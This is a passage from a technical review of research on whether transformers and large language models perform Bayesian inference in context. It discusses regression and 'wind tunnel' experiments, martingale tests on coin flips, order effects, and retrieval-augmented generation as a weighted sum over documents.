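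The correct posterior for natural language is unknown, so researchers can see that a model becomes more confident as demonstrations accumulate, but not whether its confidence rises by the right amount. When a program generates the data from known rules, they can calculate the exact posterior prediction for every prompt and compare it with the model's full output distribution. The GINC experiments did not make this comparison.

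Such a test must also rule out memorisation. If there are far more possible tasks than training sequences, a network cannot store an answer for each task and has to use the evidence in the prompt.

The test is fair because training directly rewards matching the posterior predictive distribution, so a network that fails to match it has fallen short of its training objective. For the same reason, success shows only that a transformer can compute a posterior when trained to do so.

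### When variety in training changes the prior

A network trained on a finite set of tasks could learn a prior that includes only those tasks, or one that treats them as samples from a wider range. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), by Raventós and colleagues, examined which prior transformers learn.

The tasks were linear regressions, each defined by a set of weights. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in the training data while keeping the total number of sequences at 128 million. If a network treats the M training tasks as the only possibilities, all equally probable, its ideal estimate of the weights is an average of the stored ones:

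ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²), summed over the M tasks

Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the network's prior over task weights is instead Gaussian, so that they can take any value, the ideal method is ridge regression, which fits new weights to the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero.

The two estimates differ sharply on new tasks. Suppose the training data contained only lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and a prompt comes from a line with a slope of 2.4. As examples accumulate, the first estimate settles on 3, the nearest slope in the training data, while ridge regression approaches 2.4.

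With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the first estimate on the tasks they had seen and could not solve new ones. With many more tasks, they departed from that estimate and also solved new tasks. For small transformers, this change came at about 2,900 tasks, above which their learning curves resembled those of a model trained on an unlimited variety of tasks. Training for two million steps instead of 500,000 gave similar curves, so a short training run does not seem to explain the result.

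The behaviour above the threshold, which Raventós and colleagues call non-Bayesian, is non-Bayesian only relative to the finite list of training tasks. Ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under a Gaussian prior over all weights. The network in effect uses a broader prior than its training data strictly justify. Its Bayes gap is therefore above zero relative to the finite list, and this departure allows it to generalise.

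This weakens one objection to the Bayesian account but creates another difficulty. Networks trained on GINC see only five concepts, so models trained on highly varied text need not share their failure on new concepts. However, Xie and colleagues derived their predictions from a prior that matches the training distribution. If networks can learn a broader prior, even perfect knowledge of the training data would not be enough to predict how they respond to a prompt.

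*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), by Wurgaft and colleagues, explains whether a network memorises or generalises as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The predictor that memorises the training tasks fits them better, but it becomes more complex with every task it stores. The generalising predictor fits slightly worse but stays simple. A network may therefore generalise early in training and shift towards memorisation later, and a greater variety of tasks delays the shift.

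A network can also learn to take its prior from the prompt. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, point out that ordinary training builds the prior into the network's weights, where a user cannot change it. They trained a small GPT-2 network on prompts containing 20 complete datasets from related tasks, then a few examples from the target task. The related datasets indicate which task weights are typical, so replacing them changes the prior.

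On linear regression, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard sampling method given the same datasets and the correct form of the model. When the typical weights lay outside the range used in training and the target task had few examples, the network did better than the sampling method. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network extrapolates to new priors, whereas the sampling method is still constrained by the range it was given.

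### Bayesian wind tunnels

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tests transformers on tasks for which the exact posterior can be calculated at every step. This posterior is over the task's hidden features, not the network's weights. The paper calls these tasks "wind tunnels" because they offer controlled conditions, like those in which engineers test model aircraft. Most of the transformers had about 2.7 million weights, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's.

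One task uses a secret one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The prompt reveals pairs one at a time, and the network has to predict the output for an input it has not yet seen. Each unused output is equally probable, so after 12 pairs the correct prediction gives probability 1/8 to each of the remaining eight outputs, for an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, far too many for the network to memorise.

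The transformer's entropy differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits. Since two different distributions can have the same entropy, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions and found a KL divergence of less than 0.001 nats for new inputs. The match is very close, but the task is easier than one might expect from the number of possible mappings. A program can make the exact prediction without evaluating any complete mapping, by listing the outputs that have already appeared and spreading its probability evenly over the rest.

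Tracking a hidden Markov model is more demanding. Each sequence came from a new model with five hidden states and five visible symbols, and a header gave the model's transition and emission probabilities. To predict well, the network had to update its estimate of the hidden state with each new symbol and then account for the state's next transition, as the standard forward algorithm does.

The results are slightly confusing because Agarwal and colleagues report an entropy error of 0.000075 bits for a transformer tuned to the task, but 0.049 bits for one of almost the same size in their comparison of architectures. In their follow-up paper, they describe the match more cautiously as within 0.05 bits. Even the larger error is small compared with the 2.3 bits of entropy in a uniform guess among five symbols.

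The tuned network also worked on sequences longer than the 20 symbols it was trained on. Its error rose gradually to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50, whereas a network that had memorised a procedure for exactly 20 steps would probably have failed abruptly after the 20th. Attention in the top two layers was essential for this. A version trained without it had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, but 1.79 bits at 50.

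In the wind tunnel, the transition probabilities are given in the header and only the current state is hidden, whereas in Xie and colleagues' GINC the transition probabilities are themselves the hidden concept, and the network has to infer them from the text. The wind tunnel experiment therefore tests inference within a known concept, but not the weighing of one concept against another.

### Other architectures in the same tests

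Agarwal and colleagues also trained Mamba, LSTMs and plain feedforward networks, which have neither attention nor a running memory. They added a recall task, in which the prompt lists pairs of symbols and the model must give the partner of one symbol. The first two columns give the entropy error in bits, and the last gives recall accuracy with 16 pairs.

| Network | One-to-one mappings | Hidden Markov models | Recall |
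|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | not listed |

They explain the pattern by dividing Bayesian inference into three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating beliefs about something that changes, and retrieving an earlier item by its content. They say transformers have all three, Mamba struggles with retrieval, and LSTMs can only accumulate evidence.

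The LSTM failed on hidden Markov models in the wind tunnel, even though LSTMs did better than transformers on GINC, which also consists of hidden Markov models. This is probably because GINC has only five transition tables, which a network can store in its weights during training. In the wind tunnel, the table is new each time, so the network has to read it from the header and apply it. If this explanation is right, whether an architecture can do Bayesian inference depends on what computing the posterior requires. The wind tunnel results come from one training procedure, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might narrow the differences.

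Transformers did less well on a task with continuous values. A transformer with 857,000 parameters had to infer three regression weights from six noisy examples. The KL divergence between its predictions and the exact ones was 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 for a feedforward network of the same size.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) required the network to work out which kind of rule it was seeing as well as the rule itself, which the earlier tasks had not done. Before each sequence, a program chose at random between a structured kind of rule and an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. A language model would similarly have to identify a concept before applying it.

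Rotations are a simple example. Sixteen symbols stand in a circle, and the rule moves every symbol the same number of places. One pair of symbols gives no evidence, because any pair is equally probable under a rotation and an arbitrary mapping. A second pair with the same shift has probability 1 under a rotation but only 1/15 under an arbitrary mapping, so if the prior odds were even, they are now 15 to 1 in favour of a rotation. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by 14, to 210 to 1, and the posterior reaches 0.995.

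A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned some of these comparisons almost perfectly and others not at all. The table gives its average entropy error in bits, both when each symbol kept its meaning throughout training and when the program reassigned meanings for every sequence.

| Structured rule | Fixed meanings | New meanings each time |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols swap in pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |
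| Rotation (add a constant) | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiply by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Multiply, then add a constant | 1.11 | not listed |

An ideal Bayesian predictor does just as well when the symbols change meaning if a header states their new order, as it did for rotations. The transformer lost nearly everything that distinguished a rotation from an arbitrary mapping. Increasing its size to 316 million weights reduced the error only from 1.28 to 1.17 bits. A network trained just to read the header did so perfectly, but one that had to read it and then add a constant was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

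The network can apply pairwise swaps whatever the symbols are named because it only has to detect when an earlier output reappears as an input, then return the input that produced it. Attention is well suited to this matching. The network also distinguished swaps from rules that move symbols in cycles of three, with an error of about 0.08 bits. Neither kind of rule is a special case of the other, so the network had learned more than a preference for narrower rules.

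The failures point to a gap between the theorems and practice. Zhang and colleagues and Wakayama and Suzuki both analyse the network with the lowest penalty on its training data, but training adjusts the weights step by step and may never find that network. For the rule that multiplies and then adds, a network with 25 million weights did no better than the small one. Dalal and colleagues did not try the longer training or the gradual introduction of harder cases that they had used for rotations, so it is unknown whether a transformer could learn this rule if trained differently.

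Together, the regression and wind tunnel experiments show that transformers can compute posteriors of this kind, and that training determines whether they compute one and which one. But each of these networks was trained on the same kind of sequences it was tested on. A language model has to acquire any such ability indirectly, from documents whose concepts nobody has listed. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), their follow-up on larger models, Agarwal and colleagues say they do not claim that language models compute true posteriors for natural language.

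## Tests of whether large language models update as Bayes' rule requires

Researchers test how a large language model updates by giving it simple sequences, such as coin flips, for which they can calculate the Bayesian answer. They do not know the model's prior, so the most general test is whether the model has a property that all Bayesian learners in a given class must have, whatever their priors.

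### Exchangeability and the martingale property

When someone tosses a bent coin, heads, heads, tails is exactly as probable as tails, heads, heads, so the order of the results reveals nothing about the coin. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) formally defines a sequence X₁, …, Xₙ as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Earlier flips still help predict the next one, because many heads make another head more likely.

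De Finetti's theorem describes every infinite exchangeable sequence. Its probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn a hidden parameter θ at random and then drawn each item independently, given θ:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ

For the coin, θ is the long-run share of heads. The formula contains a prior, π, and a likelihood, so predicting the next item of an exchangeable sequence amounts to Bayesian inference about θ, even if θ was never written down. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that uncertainty about θ is then just uncertainty about the items not yet seen. With an infinite record of the flips, the coin's bias would be known exactly.

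Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, built their test on a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. If order is irrelevant, the next item and an item many places later must have the same distribution, given the data so far:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k

Suppose a language model is given a series of coin flips and generates more flips itself. If it updates as Bayes' rule requires, its prediction for the next flip, averaged over many such continuations, must equal its prediction before it generated any, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin.

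For example, a learner with a uniform prior over the coin's bias predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips, which is 0.6 after two heads in three flips. The next flip has a 0.6 probability of being heads, which would raise the prediction to 4/6, and a 0.4 probability of being tails, which would lower it to 3/6. The average prediction after that flip is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as the current prediction.

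If a model's average prediction drifts, it cannot be a Bayesian learner that treats the items as independent given θ. Passing the test does not prove that a model is such a learner, since some learners have the martingale property but still respond to the order of the items.

### What the martingale test found

Falck and colleagues motivate the test with a drug trial of 100 patients. Halfway through, a company uses a language model to generate data for the remaining 50 patients and decides from the result whether to stop the trial. If the model's predictions drift as it generates the data, the decision depends partly on evidence the model made up.

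Falck and colleagues used three kinds of artificial data. The first was coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a 1. The second was numbers drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third was a list of patients, in which 70% of those with a fever and 30% of those without one had a disease. The prompts described the data as independent and identically distributed. Each prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 flips or numbers, or about 80 to 100 patients.

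Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. For each setting with flips or numbers, a model generated 200 continuations, either half as long as the data or twice as long. One statistic compared the average of the first half of each continuation with that of the second half. The other measured whether the relation between two generated items depended on the distance between them. The researchers compared both statistics with the range in which an exact Bayesian learner's values would fall 95% of the time.

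Most models stayed within the range on short continuations of coin flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they left it more often on long ones. When Llama-2 and Mistral were given 100 flips and generated 1,000 more, the generated flips drifted steadily towards 1. On Gaussian data with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short continuations, although many passed when the mean was 0. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records.

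GPT-3.5 passed the drift test on the Gaussian data, but its generated numbers had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian learner who knows that the variance is 1, and is unsure only of the mean, must produce numbers with a variance above 1.

The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than the others, because occasional lapses accumulate. If 1% of generated items are lapses, at least one appears in 22% of 25-item continuations and 63% of 100-item continuations. Falck and colleagues relied mainly on short continuations for this reason, and discarded outlying ones. The failures on Gaussian data are stronger evidence, though a number such as "−1.3" takes several tokens and is harder to generate than a single digit.

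A further test measured how quickly a model's uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks as it sees more flips. For Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty shrank more slowly than for an exact learner, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the exact learner. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models further trained to follow instructions, did worst overall. That training may be the cause, but six models are too few to establish it.

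### What order effects refute

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They state the hypothesis for exchangeable data, and their results are good evidence against a learner that treats such data as exchangeable, but many other Bayesian learners would fail the same test.

Suppose a learner considers two concepts equally probable. One is a fair coin, and the other is a "streaky" process that repeats its last result with probability 0.8. The learner sees two heads and two tails, in one of two orders, and applies Bayes' rule exactly:

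| Flips seen | Posterior of "streaky" | Probability of heads next | Probability of heads one flip later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads, tails, tails | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Heads, tails, heads, tails | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The learner makes different predictions when the same four flips come in a different order, and its prediction for the next flip differs from its prediction for the one after. It therefore violates both exchangeability and the martingale property without making any mistake.

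Order effects are compatible with Xie and colleagues' theory, because the joins between demonstrations affect the predictions of their mixture of hidden Markov models.

Falck and colleagues anticipate this reply. They grant that Xie and colleagues' model is not exchangeable, but argue that its assumptions make it behave almost as if it were, because the proof approximates the probability of a prompt by a product over demonstrations. But that approximation allows a constant error for each demonstration, so the total error can grow as the prompt gets longer. In GINC, the bound on the delimiter error alone is at least 8.8 nats per demonstration, so the proof does not guarantee that order has little effect.

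Falck and colleagues have a better argument based on the wording of the prompts, which described the data as "independent, identically distributed". A model that conditioned correctly on this description would put nearly all its weight on exchangeable concepts. The failures show that these models did not reliably do so, which matters to anyone who uses them to fill in missing data.

A model that fails such a test can still be coherent, as the learner in the table is. Any model that generates one token at a time defines a consistent probability for every text, and each of its predictions is a conditional probability under that distribution. Falck and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a failing model does not follow "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) makes the same error when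 it repeats the claim that the model's predictions become incoherent. A model that drifts on trial data is instead wrongly treating the patients' positions in the list as informative.

### When "Bayesian" explains nothing

One can write any sequence model as a Bayesian mixture, so defending the Bayesian account by widening the class of learners weakens it. The mixture treats each possible text, up to some maximum length, as a separate concept whose prior is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. Each new token eliminates the texts that disagree with it, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives exactly the model's own predictions. This works equally well for a badly broken model, so the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian has content only if someone specifies, or at least restricts, the concepts and the prior beforehand.

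Even a loose restriction on the prior can be enough to provide evidence against Bayesian updating. If GPT-3.5 were a Bayesian learner with some prior over the coin's bias, its overconfidence after few flips would require a prior concentrated near the true value. But such a prior would also keep its uncertainty low after many flips, and GPT-3.5's uncertainty was then too high. Falck and colleagues conclude that even an unusual prior is unlikely to explain both results.

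According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), a Bayesian model can help explain a system that is only roughly Bayesian, and the differences between the two are informative. Several later studies take this approach by choosing a specific Bayesian learner and measuring how far a language model departs from it.

### Biased coins

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute the models' errors more to poor priors than to poor updating. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Across 50 wordings of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt did little to correct this. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated,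 and instruction-tuned models did somewhat better.

Including actual flips in the prompt worked better than describing the coin. Three flips brought predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips improved them further, though some error remained even after 100. Larger models did no better. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion weights, the largest model was mostly worse than the smaller ones.

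Gupta and colleagues then examined the updates themselves by comparing the models with a Bayesian learner that gradually forgets. They used sequences in which the chance of heads was 75% for 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. The learner keeps a count α for heads and β for tails, and predicts heads with probability α/(α + β). At each flip it multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ and adds one to the count for the side that came up. With γ = 1 it is an ordinary Bayesian learner. With a lower γ, the total weight of its evidence levels off at 1/(1 − γ) flips.

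| Model | Best-fitting γ | Evidence retained, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-trained | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |

These numbers show a larger discount than the slight one Gupta and colleagues describe. An ordinary Bayesian learner would use all 100 flips, whereas the best of these models retained the equivalent of 11 and several retained two or fewer. Such a short memory also makes estimates noisy, which could explain the error that remained after 100 flips, when the effect of a moderately strong prior should have largely worn off. The updates are therefore a larger part of the problem than Gupta and colleagues suggest.

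The coin in this experiment did change, so one could argue that a Bayesian learner who expects changes should forget old flips. This is reasonable for a memory of eight or eleven flips, but a learner who remembers only two can hardly estimate a bias.

The forgetting learner passes the martingale test even though it gives recent flips more weight and is therefore sensitive to order. Suppose it predicts heads with probability p and gives the latest flip a weight of w. Its prediction becomes (1 − w)p + w after heads and (1 − w)p after tails. Since heads comes up with probability p, the average prediction is still p. A model can therefore pass the test on short runs of coin flips while weighting the flips very unevenly. Forgetting would also stop uncertainty from shrinking properly, which fits what Falck and colleagues found for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5.

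### Patterns and sudden switches

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, studied how a model chooses between distinct concepts, rather than how it gradually refines an estimate of a quantity such as a coin's bias. They showed GPT-3.5 repeating sequences such as "heads, tails, tails" and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced them. For short sequences, GPT-3.5 confidently answered that the process was random. Past a certain length, which varied with the pattern, it switched rapidly to answering that the process was non-random. When asked to continue a sequence, one version of GPT-3.5 also switched sharply from random-looking flips to the exact pattern, though an older version changed more smoothly on longer patterns.

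Bigelow and colleagues take the sharp switches as evidence for Bayesian model selection, in which the predictor uses only the most probable concept. They argue that averaging over concepts would produce gradual change. But averaging can also produce a switch that looks abrupt. For example, a repeating pattern might start with odds of 1 to 1,000 relative to a fair coin. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles those odds, because it has probability 1 under the pattern and ½ under the coin. The pattern's posterior is then 3% after five flips, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. Pure selection would instead switch at a single flip, so distinguishing the two requires measuring the width of the transition.

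When GPT-3.5 generated random coin flips, its sequences had fewer long runs than real flips do. This resembles the gambler's fallacy, people's tendency to expect a change after a streak. A simple program that uses only the last five flips to steer towards the requested share of tails matched GPT-3.5's sequences better than independent flips did. When the prompt asked for a 50% chance of tails, GPT-3.5 and later models mostly alternated heads and tails.

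A model might also fail a martingale test because it predicts its training text well. If people made up many of the "random" sequences in that text, a good predictor should imitate their tendency to avoid long runs, and sequences that avoid long runs are not exchangeable. Bigelow and colleagues did not trace the bias to the training data, so this explanation is a guess.

They also warn that averaging over many prompts can hide sudden switches. This limits what one can learn from the curve that Arora and colleagues fitted to the average benefit of demonstrations. Their derivation assumes that every demonstration in a prompt is identical, so the curve depends only on the number of demonstrations and cannot show whether their order matters. After they fine-tuned the GINC models on one of the five concepts, the Bayesian curve had an average error of 7.0%, compared with 6.8% to 7.0% for the three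 alternatives. A good fit to such a curve is consistent with Bayesian updating, but also with many other explanations.

### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability and calculate how much this harms their predictions. They measure harm by the Bayes gap in log loss, which is the KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction to the language model's. If the same observations can appear in several orders, this extra loss splits into two parts:

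average loss from using one order = loss of the order-averaged prediction + cost of order

The extra log loss due to order is never negative, and it is zero only if the model makes the same prediction for every order of the observations. For example, suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.5 and a model predicts 0.4 after one order and 0.6 after another. The predictions average to 0.5, but each one adds 0.029 bits to the expected log loss.

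Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on sequences of random symbols. After 256 observations, the divergence from the Bayesian prediction, in bits, was:

| Symbols | Model | One order | Average over orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 7B | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Two | 14B | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Four | 7B | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| Four | 14B | 0.022 | 0.005 |

The two columns measure the KL divergence in opposite directions, but this makes little difference when distributions are this close. Most of the error therefore seems to come from order. The averaged predictions are very nearly Bayesian, which is what it means to call the models Bayesian "in expectation".

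The 7B model's extra loss of 0.020 bits is tiny next to the one bit of uncertainty in a fair coin flip. However, it is about seven times the roughly 0.003 bits per flip that an exact Bayesian learner loses from not knowing the coin's bias after seeing 256 flips. Using a single order of the flips therefore wastes much of the precision that 256 flips should provide.

A model that copied the observed frequencies would also do well after 256 observations, so Chlon and colleagues compared the order-averaged predictions with such a copier on shorter sequences. After four observations, with four possible symbols, the 7B model was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than the copier was. The copier is easy to beat because it gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. Adding one to each count removes nearly all the difference, but the corrected frequencies are themselves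 the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior.

They also traced the order effects to positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the input. Restarting the position numbers at each demonstration cut the variation between orders about 21-fold in the 7B model and raised the loss only slightly. Small networks trained without positional encodings showed no order effect, but they also pooled information in a way that ignores order. Language models need positional encodings because word order carries meaning.

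With ordinary prompts, the benefit of averaging predictions over different orders varies widely. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, averaging the 7B model's predictions over 16 orders of eight demonstrations improved log loss by 0.002 nats and left accuracy at about 70%. When the prompt contained pieces of evidence in an arbitrary order, averaging improved log loss by 0.10 nats per token for the same model and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B.

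### Learning functions from examples

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on continuous functions instead of coin flips. The functions came from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, with a formula called the kernel determining how smooth the functions are. The exact Bayesian prediction is easy to calculate for data from a known Gaussian process. The models saw up to 49 noisy input-output pairs and predicted the output for a new input.

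With more demonstrations, the errors of Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters generally approached those of the exact method. The 14B and 32B models performed about equally well, and both did better than the 8B. All three had much lower errors than a rule that copies the output of the nearest input seen so far.

Beating the copying rule is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that always answered zero would do at least as well as the rule. Akata and colleagues give both the functions and the noise a variance of 0.001, and copying a neighbour adds that neighbour's noise to the error. In some tests on rapidly varying functions, the language models had lower errors than the supposedly optimal method. No predictor can beat an optimal method on average, so the baseline was either imprecise or not quite optimal. The models also came close to the exact method on smooth functions,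 which is more convincing because there is more to learn from such functions.

Akata and colleagues also tried to infer the models' priors by finding which kernel made their predictions most probable. For functions of one variable, this was a kernel that produces very rough functions. But rough kernels allow for wider errors, so they tend to make any set of predictions more probable. The same analysis of an exact learner with a smooth kernel also pointed to rough functions. After a correction, smoother kernels fitted some of the language models' predictions better, although a bias towards rapidly varying functions remained.

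Further training on smooth functions moved the 8B model's errors closer to the exact method's, which shows that training can change a model's prior assumptions. The study scored single numerical answers, so it provides little evidence about whether the models' uncertainty was right.

### Training a model to update

Falck and colleagues tested whether training could teach a language model to update correctly. They trained the smaller GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin flips with random biases. The model came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still did not always pass the tests for it.

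*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined models from earlier work by Qiu and colleagues on a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to infer how much the user cares about each. One version of Gemma-2 9B had learned from the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, including the wrong ones, and another from the user's true choices.

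The version trained on the Bayesian assistant agreed with the assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices and about a third, the level expected by chance, for the original model. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either trained model's accuracy. When the version trained on the assistant disagreed with it, that version still gave more probability to the assistant's second choice (52% on average) than to its third (17%).

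Measuring agreement with the assistant favours the model trained to imitate it, so tests of the models' internal states are more informative. Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear classifiers to read an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers, then used that estimate in the exact formula for choosing a flight. For the imitation-trained model, this gave 86% agreement, barely more than the 84% for the model's own choices. For the other model, it gave 78%, compared with 69% for the model's own choices, so that model encoded useful information about the user that it did not fully use.

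They also inserted a different set of preferences into the middle layers and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. The imitation-trained model responded correctly 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the other model. The inserted preferences had to cover many tokens and eight layers to have any effect, so the model's posterior does not seem to be stored in one place.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian training gives a model usable beliefs in a way that training on true answers cannot, but "cannot" is probably too strong. A model that predicts true choices as well as possible must also match the posterior predictive distribution, for the same reason that pretraining favours this distribution. The Bayesian assistant's recommendations are less noisy than true choices because they depend only on what the model has seen, so a model can learn more from the same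 number of examples.

### Where the findings agree

Falck and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues tested different properties, although their papers' titles suggest opposite conclusions. Gupta and colleagues deliberately set exchangeability aside and found that predictions move towards the coin's true bias. This agrees with the falling errors in Akata and colleagues' function tests and the low log loss in Chlon and colleagues' tests. Falck and colleagues found that models often do not treat independent observations as interchangeable, and the discount factors and the effects of order are consistent with this. A model without special training thus tends to revise its predictions in the right direction but gives some observations more weight than others for no good reason. How it combines rival concepts remains unsettled, since the switches Bigelow and colleagues observed fit both selecting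 one concept and averaging over several.

These findings may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, which none of the studies tested. The newest models they used, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3, are from 2025 and were tested only on functions. Even the October 2026 work on Bayesian training used models from 2024. One obstacle to testing the strongest models is that the most precise tests need the probability of every possible answer, which Gupta and colleagues could not obtain for closed models. Estimating these probabilities by repeated sampling is expensive.

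Trends among older models are a poor guide to newer ones. Doubling the size of Qwen2.5 roughly halved its extra loss on random symbols, but larger Pythia models did no better than smaller ones in coin tests. Instruction training, which nearly all current assistants undergo, was associated with worse results in Falck and colleagues' tests. It was also associated with shorter memories in Gemma and Llama, but a longer memory in Mistral.

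## Retrieved passages as evidence about a concept

With coin flips, researchers know what process produced the data and can calculate how a Bayesian learner should respond. Retrieved passages are harder to analyse, partly because it is uncertain which passage contains the answer and what kind of text the question and passages belong to. Only the kind of text is a concept in the Bayesian account's sense. Both uncertainties lead to a sum weighted by Bayes' rule, so papers on "Bayesian" retrieval can look more alike than they are.

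### Which document to use

In the 2020 system that gave retrieval-augmented generation its name, Lewis and colleagues treated the document as the hidden variable. The retriever scores each document z against the question x, and the program turns the best scores into a prior, p(z | x). A second network, the generator, reads the question with one document at a time. One version of the system, RAG-Sequence, assumes that a single document accounts for the whole answer y:

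p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over the retrieved documents

Another version, RAG-Token, computes such a sum for each token of the answer and multiplies the results, so different tokens can come from different documents.

Suppose two documents with equal priors give different dates, "May 1986" in document A and "June 1994" in document B. With either document, the generator gives the month and the year in that document a probability of 0.9 each, and the other document's month and year 0.1 each. RAG-Sequence then gives "May 1986" a probability of 0.41 and the mixed-up date "May 1994" only 0.09, while RAG-Token gives each of the four combinations 0.25. They differ because RAG-Sequence in effect applies Bayes' rule as the answer grows, so that the posterior of document A is 0.9 once "May" has appeared, whereas RAG-Token uses the prior for every token.

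RAG-Token can weight documents differently for each token, which is useful when an answer draws on several of them. Lewis and colleagues had it write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway that mentioned two novels. As each title began, the posterior over documents favoured the one that mentioned that novel, but it flattened after the title's first word. The generator could also complete "The Sun Also Rises" from "The Sun" without any documents, so it apparently needed the documents to choose a title but not to finish it.

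Facts can also come straight from the documents. Lewis and colleagues asked their system about 82 world leaders who had changed between 2016 and 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from each year. It answered about 70% correctly when the copy matched the year in question, and 12% or less when it did not. Here the documents change the answer through p(y | x, z), the generator's prediction from a given document.

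The RAG-Sequence probability can be broken into ordinary token-by-token steps if the program updates the document weights after every token. Lewis and colleagues thought it could not, so they searched for likely answers separately for each document. *BERAG* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights this way to answer questions about images. Multiplying its steps together gives the RAG-Sequence formula, because the weights cancel. *BERAG* differs in its prior, which a small trained network supplies in place of the retriever's score.

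On E-VQA, a set of encyclopedic questions about images, Chen and colleagues' summing version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.4 with five documents and 71.8 with fifty. The same model, fine-tuned to read all the documents in one prompt, fell from 59.4 to 55.5. The retriever found the right document among its top five for 60.6% of questions and among its top fifty for 84.4%, but only the summing method benefited from the longer list. On Infoseek, another dataset, the summing method's score peaked at ten documents. Some of its improvement may come from a difference in training, since its two training documents always included the correct one, while the comparison model trained on five that might not.

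A sum over documents does not depend on their order, which avoids one source of error in long prompts. However, each prediction in the sum uses only one document, which is a drawback for questions that require combining facts from different documents.

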